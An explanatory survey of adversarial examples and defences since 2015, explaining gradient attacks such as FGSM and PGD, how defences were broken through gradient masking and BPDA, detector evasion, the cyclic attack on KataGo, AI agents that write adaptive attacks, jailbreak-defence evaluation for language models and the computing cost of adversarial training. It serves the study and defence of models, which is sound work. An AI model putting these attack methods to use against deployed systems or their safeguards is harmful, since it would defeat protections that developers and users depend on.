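# Adversarial defences since 2015 and what they cost in computing speed

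## What is an adversarial example, and what does defending against one cost?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, though a person would still judge it correctly. In the standard case, the input is a photograph and the model is an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. The attacker makes each pixel lighter or darker by too little for a person to notice, and the classifier gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Speech recognisers, spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness. An adversarial defence is any method that keeps a model correct on such inputs. The defences that have held up since about 2015 tend to need more computation than an undefended model.

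Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email would get it past a filter and leave it readable. Most of the field's growth came after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that barely visible changes to an image could fool deep neural networks, the many-layered models that were then starting to match people on some image benchmarks. A change computed for one network could also fool another trained on different images.

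### From pixels to scores

A digital picture is a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. CIFAR-10, the small dataset that this field uses most, holds 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, which comes to 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has millions of photographs, and models usually have to sort them into 1,000 classes.

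The simplest classifier is linear. For each class, it multiplies every number in the picture by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. It picks the class with the highest total. The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a computer vision course, give an example with a four-pixel picture whose brightness values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the constant is 1.1, so the score is −96.8. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the score is 437.9 and the classifier picks "dog". A deep network stacks many layers of this kind, with a simple non-linear function after each one.

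Training means finding good weights. The developer picks a loss, a number that is high when the scores favour a wrong class and low when they favour the right one. Software then computes the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It shifts every weight a little against its slope, which lowers the loss, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

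An attacker can use the same method to change the picture instead of the weights. The attacker computes the slopes for the pixels and shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. This takes one forward pass through the network to get the scores and one backward pass to get the slopes, about the same work as one training step on that picture.

### The one-step attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

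x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. ∇ₓ L is the list of slopes of the loss, one per pixel value, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Epsilon (ε) is the most any single value may change. The attack therefore raises each value by ε where the slope is positive and lowers it by ε where the slope is negative.

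On a linear model one can see exactly why this does so much damage. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ plus a constant. If the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, every one of the n changes pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

No other change within the limit shifts the score further. In the four-pixel example, "dog" leads "cat" by 534.7. The dog weights minus the cat weights are 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0, and their absolute values add up to 7.1. An attacker who may move each pixel by 8 brightness levels can therefore cut the lead by 8 × 7.1 = 56.8. The answer is still "dog" because four pixels are too few to close the gap.

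If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.03, an attack on a full CIFAR-10 picture with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 shifts the score by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, which is close to 1. Random noise of the same strength typically shifts the score by less than 0.02, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel. The attacker's advantage over noise is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 here and about 390 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models. This is why a model can classify grainy pictures well and still fail on a doctored one that looks cleaner.

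Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The test used an ε of 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits easily because the ink is almost pure black on white. Much smaller changes can work on photographs. An ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep network, on an ImageNet picture.

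Goodfellow and colleagues thought the linear account also applied to deep networks, because designers deliberately keep these networks close to linear to make them easy to train. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined at the edges. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many of these pieces, which refutes the linear account's assumption that it stays within one. The attack can still succeed, however, if neighbouring pieces slope in roughly the same direction.

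A recent proof makes this more precise for one class of networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks (the standard design for images) that sort inputs into two classes by whether the output is positive or negative. They proved that for a network with random weights, a single gradient step on the input flips the answer with probability at least 95%. A simplified version of the argument follows the gradient continuously instead of in one jump, and it goes like this:

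- The output is probably no larger than some constant a.
- The gradient at the starting input probably has length at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from that input, the gradient probably changes by no more than C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.
- Moving downhill over that distance therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so a positive output turns negative.

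This requires only that the gradient change slowly, not that the network be exactly linear. For typical inputs, the required change is on the order of the input's length divided by the square root of the number of input dimensions, times a constant that the theorem leaves open. Without that constant, it is about 2% of the length for a CIFAR-10 picture. The result covers untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, so it doesn't show how training changes the weakness, but it does suggest that the weakness exists before training.

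### Several small steps

A single large step relies on slopes measured at the starting point, and in a deep network the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures them again after every small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the field's reference attack. With δₜ for the change to the picture after t steps, the update is

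δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δₜ, y)) )

The step size is α. Each step now uses the gradient at the altered picture x + δₜ, so it takes account of the steps before it. Wherever the total change to a value exceeds ε, the projection Π cuts it back to ε. The starting change δ₀ is random, within the same limit.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses an ε of 8/255 and an α of 2/255, which is typical for CIFAR-10. A pixel value of 100 may then end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the slope is positive, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection brings back to 108. If the slope then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the value. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step.

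The extra steps cause more errors. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so the 20-step attack takes about twenty times the computation of FGSM.

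To test whether a cleverer attack could do much better than PGD, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The final losses were all close together, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. Their experiments support this conjecture but don't prove it, and an adversarial example may still exist near a picture even when PGD fails to find one.

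### What robust accuracy measures

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. It is usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, applied to each pixel value separately. Some tests instead cap the overall length of the change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels heavily or many pixels lightly.

Real attackers don't have to limit the size of their changes to such a budget. Someone trying to fool a face recognition system can wear printed glasses frames, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, lists among the attacks that work in the physical world. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a definition of adversarial examples that doesn't mention small changes, and calls the budgeted version a toy game for basic research. Researchers use the budgeted version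 because paying people to label every attacked picture would be slow and expensive, and if the change is small enough, they can assume that the old label still holds. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) accepts that a model which passes such a test may fail against a freer attacker, but adds that a model which fails it will almost certainly fail against the freer attacker too, so bad results on these benchmarks are more informative than good ones.

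A test also has to specify what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and its defence. Companies often keep their weights private, but Carlini and colleagues justify the white-box assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. An attacker without the weights can also train a substitute model, create adversarial examples for it, and rely on them to fool the original model.

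An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Suppose a defence makes the slopes useless, for example by rounding the input so coarsely that small changes have no effect on the loss. PGD then fails because it has no slope to follow, but the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation may find them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) conclude in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one must be tuned to the defence it targets.

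Two percentages summarise a defended classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The figure means very little without both details, as the CIFAR-10 network above is 56% or 46% robust depending on the attack. To make results comparable, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Because the set is not tuned to each defence, a leaderboard figure is an upper bound on how well the model would do against a determined opponent.

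### Three kinds of computing cost

Papers on defences often describe a method as "expensive" or "efficient" without making clear which cost they mean, and there are at least three.

Training cost is the computation a developer uses once to build the model, and inference cost is the computation needed each time the model is used. Researchers count both in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The linear CIFAR-10 classifier needs 30,720 multiplications and about as many additions per picture, so its inference cost is roughly 61,000 FLOPs. The two costs can change independently. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous best CIFAR-10 defence with 20% fewer FLOPs in training and 70% fewer in inference, mostly because they trained a smaller model on more data. The inference reduction is likely to matter more for a model that will handle billions of requests.

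Latency is the time between an input arriving and the answer being ready, and FLOPs are a poor guide to it. Graphics chips get their speed from processing many inputs in batches. For example, a chip that takes 0.2 seconds to process a batch of 256 pictures handles 1,280 pictures per second. If pictures arrive at that same rate, the batch takes 0.2 seconds to fill and another 0.2 to process, so the first picture waits 0.4 seconds for an answer. A car on a motorway covers about 12 metres in that time. Adding a second chip would double the number of pictures processed per second, but a full batch would still take 0.2 seconds to process.

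The time a defence takes also depends on whether its work can run in parallel, even when the number of FLOPs is the same. A chip with spare capacity may run the model on 20 altered copies of a picture at once in little more than the usual time. But if each of the 20 runs starts from the result of the last, the answer takes about 20 times as long, and adding more hardware of the same speed won't help.

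Making a model robust can also make it less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that, on average, the robust models made more mistakes on such pictures in every benchmark category. Vassilev and colleagues call this trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent.

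## Which defences have been tried since 2015, and which held up?

Researchers have published hundreds of defences against adversarial examples since 2015, and adversarial training has held up best. Later attacks have lowered the robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for it in 2017 by only one or two percentage points. Most of the other well-known defences lost nearly all their robustness once someone designed attacks specifically against them.

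### The first attempts

In 2013 Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could use a model's gradients to get malicious PDF files past a malware detector. A few months later Szegedy and colleagues reported the same kind of weakness in deep networks and tried a defence. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training pictures and kept replacing part of the pool with fresh ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of test digits, against about 1.3% with the best ordinary training method they mention. This small gain in clean accuracy doesn't show how well the network resisted new attacks. Each adversarial example also took a slow search to make, so the method was impractical for large networks.

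FGSM, the one-step attack, removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to minimise the average of its losses on each original digit and on the FGSM version of that digit, which they recomputed as the network's weights changed. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still got 86% to 90% of attacked digits wrong. The FGSM-trained network was still confident when it misclassified an attacked digit, at 81.4% on average.

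The test used the same one-step attack as the training, which can hide a serious flaw. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and found that it classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked pictures correctly, but 0.0% of pictures attacked with PGD, a multi-step attack. It did better on FGSM-attacked pictures than on unaltered ones (90.3%). This can happen because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes, so the pattern it adds reveals the label, and a network can learn to use that.

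### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed a different kind of defence in late 2015. A classifier's last step usually turns its class scores z into probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Papernot and colleagues trained a network at a high temperature, then trained a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. They set T back to 1 to use the second network. They expected training on the more even probabilities to produce a smoother function that small changes to the input would affect less. On one network they tested, the attacker's success rate fell from 95% to less than 0.5%.

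Much of the apparent protection came from numerical rounding. With two classes and a temperature of T = 1, a network needs a lead of about 4.6 in its scores to be 99% confident. With T = 100, it needs a lead of about 460, so it learns to produce leads that large. When T returns to 1, a lead of 460 gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The slope of the loss with respect to the scores is then exactly zero, so an attack that follows this slope can't tell which way to change the input.

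The scores themselves still change when the picture changes. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner first released attacks that follow the slopes of the scores and skip the softmax. The attacks succeeded on 100% of the pictures the two researchers tried, with or without distillation. Researchers now call this kind of failure gradient masking, in which the defence hides the slopes that an attacker would follow but does not remove the adversarial examples.

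### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Some trained a second network to tell attacked pictures from clean ones. Others looked for statistical traces of an attack, or switched off random parts of the classifier and checked whether its answer changed.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors and got past all of them. A detector that computes a score for "this picture looks attacked" has slopes of its own, so the attacker can add its loss to the classifier's:

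L_total = L_classifier + c · L_detector

Here both losses are low when the attacker succeeds, and the constant c sets the weight of evasion. A single search then finds a picture that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts.

Some of the statistical traces were also specific to MNIST. The pixels around the edge of an MNIST image are nearly always black, unlike those in ordinary photographs, and the attacks of the time altered them, so one detector could do well just by checking the border for changes. The method that switched off random parts of the network did best because it forced the attacker to make larger changes, but it didn't stop the attack.

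### Gradient masking at ICLR 2018

Mądry and colleagues released their PGD-based adversarial training in June 2017. Within a few months, several rival defences were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that conference that had no mathematical guarantee but whose authors claimed robustness against white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

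One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of on/off switches. With ten switches, a brightness of 0.37 might turn on the first three and leave the rest off. Raising the brightness to 0.39 flips no switch, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide PGD. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the scores, but a smooth approximation to compute the slopes. This method, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), cut the robust accuracy of thermometer encoding without adversarial training to 0% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

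Another defence resized each picture by a random amount and padded it with a random border before classifying it. Slopes computed for one random draw are a poor guide to the next, so ordinary PGD does badly. Athalye and colleagues instead followed the average slope over many draws, and robust accuracy on ImageNet again fell to 0%. A third defence, PixelDefend, cleaned each input with a generative model (one trained to produce realistic pictures). The cleaning took such a long computation that its slopes became useless. They therefore computed slopes as if the cleaning left the picture unchanged, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9%.

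The two defences that didn't rely on gradient masking both used adversarial training. Athalye's group measured 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the network from Mądry's group, which had reported about the same figure.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs that a reader can check for without writing code. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, and an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed. When a paper's own results break one of these rules, the test attack is probably failing for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) still name gradient masking and its variants as the most common reason for incorrect robustness claims.

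### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

After 2018, more authors tested their defences with adaptive attacks. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen published defences they re-tested in 2020. *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that the original evaluations of these defences had already been adaptive. The original attacks were often too weak, for example because they targeted only one part of the defence.

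The measured robustness of a k-winners-take-all network can depend heavily on the attack used. Each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change in the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps suddenly and its gradient at one point poorly predicts the loss nearby. RobustBench lists a network of this type with 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Running a gradient-free attack from 30 starting points, along with one more restart of a gradient-based attack, reduced this to 7.40%. In an adaptive evaluation, a different k-winners-take-all network had 0.16% robust accuracy, even though it had also been adversarially trained.

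### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The re-tests took a lot of expert time, and the researchers who did them couldn't keep up with the number of new defences. In 2020 Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks on every model with no settings to tune:

- The first is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size, halving it when progress stalls. It follows the ordinary training loss.
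- The second is the same attack with a different loss, which divides the correct class's lead over its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2, the result is 4/8 = 0.5. Multiplying every score by 100, as distillation roughly does, still gives 0.5, so the attacker's slopes don't vanish.
- The third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
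- The fourth tries random square patches and keeps those that help. It uses no slopes, so gradient masking alone can't defeat it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from papers at recent leading conferences. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench then also standardised the dataset, the type of perturbation and its maximum size. It excludes defences that use random numbers or run an optimisation for each input, because a fixed set of attacks tends to overestimate their robustness. Anyone can download most of the listed models and attack them, and a model's score on the leaderboard drops when someone finds a stronger attack.

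Several entries show why that correction matters. MeanSparse, a method added to an existing robust network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would have made it the best model on the list. Attacks using BPDA cut its score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. A defence built on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone attacked it with adversarial examples made for the ordinary network underneath. Four other defences on the list have robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, and two of them appeared at major conferences.

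One network on the list is mathematically proven to classify at least 32.24% of test pictures correctly after any change within the budget. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proven figure is almost as high as it could be. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, about half that of the leading models.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoAttack with a large pool of other attacks over a range of budgets. It scored each attack by how close it came to the best result that any attack in the pool found for each picture. With the usual per-pixel limit, AutoAttack scored above 98% on all 13 models set aside for testing. This suggests that its figures for adversarially trained models are close to what any known attack would find. AutoAttack can need up to 7,566 forward and backward passes per picture, compared with 40 for 20-step PGD.

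The choice of budget is a bigger problem for the rankings. A model that leads at 4/255 may fall behind at 8/255 if its accuracy drops faster. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, all ten ImageNet models they tested moved at least two places.

### The CIFAR-10 record

Researchers can use RobustBench to follow progress on a single problem over years. The table lists the best models at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with each model's accuracy under the strongest known attack against it.

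| Year | Additional training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million computer-generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million computer-generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first row is the network of Mądry and colleagues. Its robust accuracy is less than two points below what they measured with 20-step PGD, an unusually small correction for a defence from 2017. The last row is from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained a large network on a very large number of generated images.

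Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between 2017 and 2020, and by fewer than 8 between 2020 and 2024. Better training methods helped, but most of the later gain depended on additional training images and the computation to use them. Among entries that list no additional images, the best robust accuracy has risen by about one point, from 57.14% in October 2020 to 58.09% now.

The 73.71% model still led the leaderboard in April 2026, but the list then contained no entry newer than 2024. Some groups may have stopped submitting models or switched to working on language models, so the lack of a higher score doesn't prove that researchers have run out of ideas.

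### Defences that still fail for simple reasons

Better tests haven't stopped weak defences from reaching top conferences. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence with a reported accuracy of over 60% on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, half the brightness range. No classifier can achieve that, because an attacker with that budget can turn every pixel of every digit the same medium grey. The images are then identical, so a classifier can only guess among the ten classes and will be right about 10% of the time.

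The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%), so its attack was less effective than leaving the inputs unchanged. Carlini found that the test code applied BPDA where it shouldn't have, and changing that one line brought accuracy down to 0%. The authors responded by adding a rounding step, which another one-line change defeated. Carlini broke their third version by commenting out a single line.

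By then Carlini alone had broken more than 30 published defences, which is a good reason to doubt any new defence until independent researchers have attacked it. This doesn't mean all defences are worthless, since many of those he broke relied on the same few mistaken ideas.

### Superhuman Go programs

Image classifiers might be an unfair test, because they make many mistakes even without an attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a common assumption in AI safety that systems will naturally become robust as they get more capable. The board game Go is a good test of this assumption because the best programs play far better than any human, the rules are exact, and the programs train by playing against an opponent.

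In 2022 Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacker. Its best-known method, the cyclic attack, gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the ring.

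Tseng and colleagues tested three defences for Go programs in 2024. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to train on hand-made positions containing the attack. The second was to repeatedly train a new attacker and then train KataGo against it. The third was to train a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

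Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack. Adversarial training has worked better on images, where the network of Mądry and colleagues kept nearly all its measured robustness against new attacks. One plausible reason is that a budget of 8/255 limits an image attacker to small changes around a known picture, whereas a Go attacker can steer the game into a huge variety of positions. Training on some cyclic positions doesn't seem to teach the program the general idea, which a human player can grasp after seeing a few games.

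### Can AI agents do the re-testing?

If there are too few experts to check every defence, AI agents might do some of the work. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether agents can. The team searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a large public archive over ten years, and narrowed these down to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code wouldn't run even after several hours of effort, usually because it needed outdated software. The team got 51 implementations from 46 papers working, and added 24 simplified ones from a course that teaches people to break defences.

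The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and has to produce altered pictures within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. The researchers split the task into four steps, and the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model from the AI company Anthropic, show where it got stuck:

1. It got 31 of the 51 real defences to run as a single function from picture to scores.
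2. It made 22 of these differentiable, so that they gave slopes.
3. It got a working one-step attack on 13.
4. It extended the attack to several steps on 11, and so broke 21% of the real defences.

Most failures happened before the attack itself began. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Among the defences that did run, the usual obstacle was a component without usable slopes, the same problem that Athalye and colleagues had dealt with by hand in 2018.

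In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025), the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The models tested are now well over a year old, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

*Claudini* (2026) adds similar evidence from language models. AI agents wrote and improved their own white-box attacks, which outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody could automate adaptive attacks now looks much weaker. An agent can read each defence's code and write a new attack for it, so it doesn't need one attack that works on everything. If running such agents becomes cheap and routine, researchers will have little excuse for publishing a defence that a one-line change can break, though attackers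 can use the same agents.

### Did the field get nowhere?

In July 2024 Nicholas Carlini gave a talk to AI safety researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, to warn them about what might happen to their field. Later that year, in *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, Casper (2024) quoted him as saying that researchers wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere". In the transcript, Carlini uses the milder phrase "very limited progress".

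Carlini cited another defence demonstration, in which a one-character change reversed the direction of the attack and a classifier with 92% clean accuracy fell to 5%. He expected the objection that a field should be judged by its best work, so he also cited the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2020 the record seemed to be rising in a nearly straight line, which would have reached around 90% by 2024, but the actual figure was far lower.

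Measured robustness has improved substantially. In 2017 an attacker could change the answer on about half of the pictures that the best model had classified correctly. For the 2024 model the share is about a fifth. This still provides little security against an attacker who can choose among many pictures, since only one has to work. The comparison also covers only tiny photographs and barely visible changes.

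Carlini suggested that the problem may have been too hard, because it gives the attacker full knowledge of the model and control of every pixel. If so, slow progress on CIFAR-10 doesn't necessarily mean slow progress against real attackers, who often have less knowledge and control. But real attackers can also make large changes, which can make them harder to defend against.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move to language models has made the problem harder. For images, researchers agree on what counts as a wrong answer and how much the attacker may change the input. Neither is clear for language models, where the attacker wants a "harmful" answer and may type anything. Attacks are also harder to search for, because text consists of separate words and an attacker can't adjust it in small steps by following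 a gradient. When the paper appeared, people were still finding better attacks than automated methods did.

Tests of defences for language models are unreliable in ways that tests on CIFAR-10 are not. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack may fool the judge as well. A defence that filters answers with a similar judge can get a nearly perfect score without being secure, because it blocks the same answers that the judge would count as harmful. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

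Rando and colleagues discuss the view that a jailbreak defence, which stops a model from giving forbidden answers, might be easier to build than a robust classifier, because it only has to prevent certain outputs rather than get every answer right. Some researchers also argue that a combination of imperfect safeguards could be good enough in practice. Rando and colleagues reply that people who can't solve the small, well-defined problem have little hope of solving the larger, vaguer one. They recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding choose narrow problems with exact definitions, like the one the image budget once provided. The argument reappeared at the ICML conference in 2026 under the title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

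The evidence since then is mixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that none of 12 language-model defences withstood strong adaptive attacks, much as the image defences had failed in 2018 and 2020. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four leading models by the estimated cost of reliably getting dangerous help from them. Two could be broken for under $300, while for the other two FAR.AI found no attack that worked universally for less than about $14,000.

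## Why does adversarial training slow training down?

Adversarial training is slow because it runs a new attack on the model for every weight update. With the 10-step attack that is common on CIFAR-10, an update takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. Since 2019 researchers have tried to reduce this, mostly by using fewer attack steps. Some of these faster methods work well, but with others the model loses nearly all its robustness partway through training.

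### A minimisation with a maximisation inside

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss low after the worst change an attacker could make to each picture:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Inside the brackets the weights stay fixed, and δ ranges over every change within the budget.

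The inner maximum has an exact formula for a linear model with two classes, but not for a deep network, so the developer approximates it with PGD. If there were only one worst change and the attack found it exactly, the slopes of the loss at that change would also be the slopes of the inner maximum (Danskin's theorem). This is why the developer can update the weights on attacked pictures as if they were ordinary training data.

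One training step on a batch of pictures goes like this:

1. Pick a random starting change δ for each picture, within the budget.
2. Improve δ with K steps of PGD, each of which runs the network forward and backward.
3. Run the network forward on the attacked pictures and backward to get the slopes for the weights, then update the weights.

By the next time training uses a picture, the weights have changed and the old perturbation δ may no longer be the worst one, so the attack has to start again.

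### Counting the work

An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass. An adversarial training step with K attack steps needs K + 1 of each, so Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that adversarial training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. For 10 attack steps that would be 11 times as much, but Bartoldson and colleagues arrive at 9 because not all backward passes take the same amount of computation.

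During a full backward pass, each layer computes slopes for its inputs, which the layer before it needs, and slopes for its own weights. Each of these takes about as much work as the layer's forward pass. A full backward pass therefore costs about two forward passes, and an ordinary training step costs three. An attack needs only the slopes for the pixels, so it can skip the weights, and one attack step costs two forward passes instead of three. The full count for Bartoldson and colleagues' training step is:

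| Part of the step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Scores for the unaltered pictures, for the attack to use | 1 |
| 10 attack steps at 2 each | 20 |
| Scores for the unaltered and attacked pictures, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass for the weights, through both sets of pictures | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

The total of 27 forward passes is 9 times the 3 needed for ordinary training. This count includes the unaltered pictures because Bartoldson and colleagues used a loss called TRADES. The plain objective above needs only the attacked pictures, so it takes 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times ordinary training. Code that computes the weight slopes during the attack and discards them would need 33, which gives the factor of 11.

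The two ways of counting predict that training with 7 attack steps takes 5.7 or 8 times as long as ordinary training. Measured times fall between these figures. For a CIFAR-10 network, Shafahi and colleagues list 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes for training with 7 attack steps, which is 6.9 times as long.

Extra hardware helps less than one might expect, because each attack step has to wait for the previous one. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) train on about 49,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in batches of 128 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), which takes about 38,300 sequential weight updates. With 10 attack steps per update, the total rises to about 421,000 sequential forward-backward passes. A developer can split each batch across several chips, but this doesn't reduce the number of sequential passes. According to Shafahi and colleagues, one team that trained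 a robust ImageNet model in 2019 with 30 attack steps spread batches of 4,096 pictures over 128 GPUs (graphics chips).

### TRADES

Plain adversarial training uses only attacked pictures, so it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds one:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

f(x) stands for the network's class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The constant β sets the weight given to stability relative to accuracy.

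Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 90% on the original picture and 60% on the attacked one. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, the total loss is 1.24, nearly all of it from the change in the network's probabilities.

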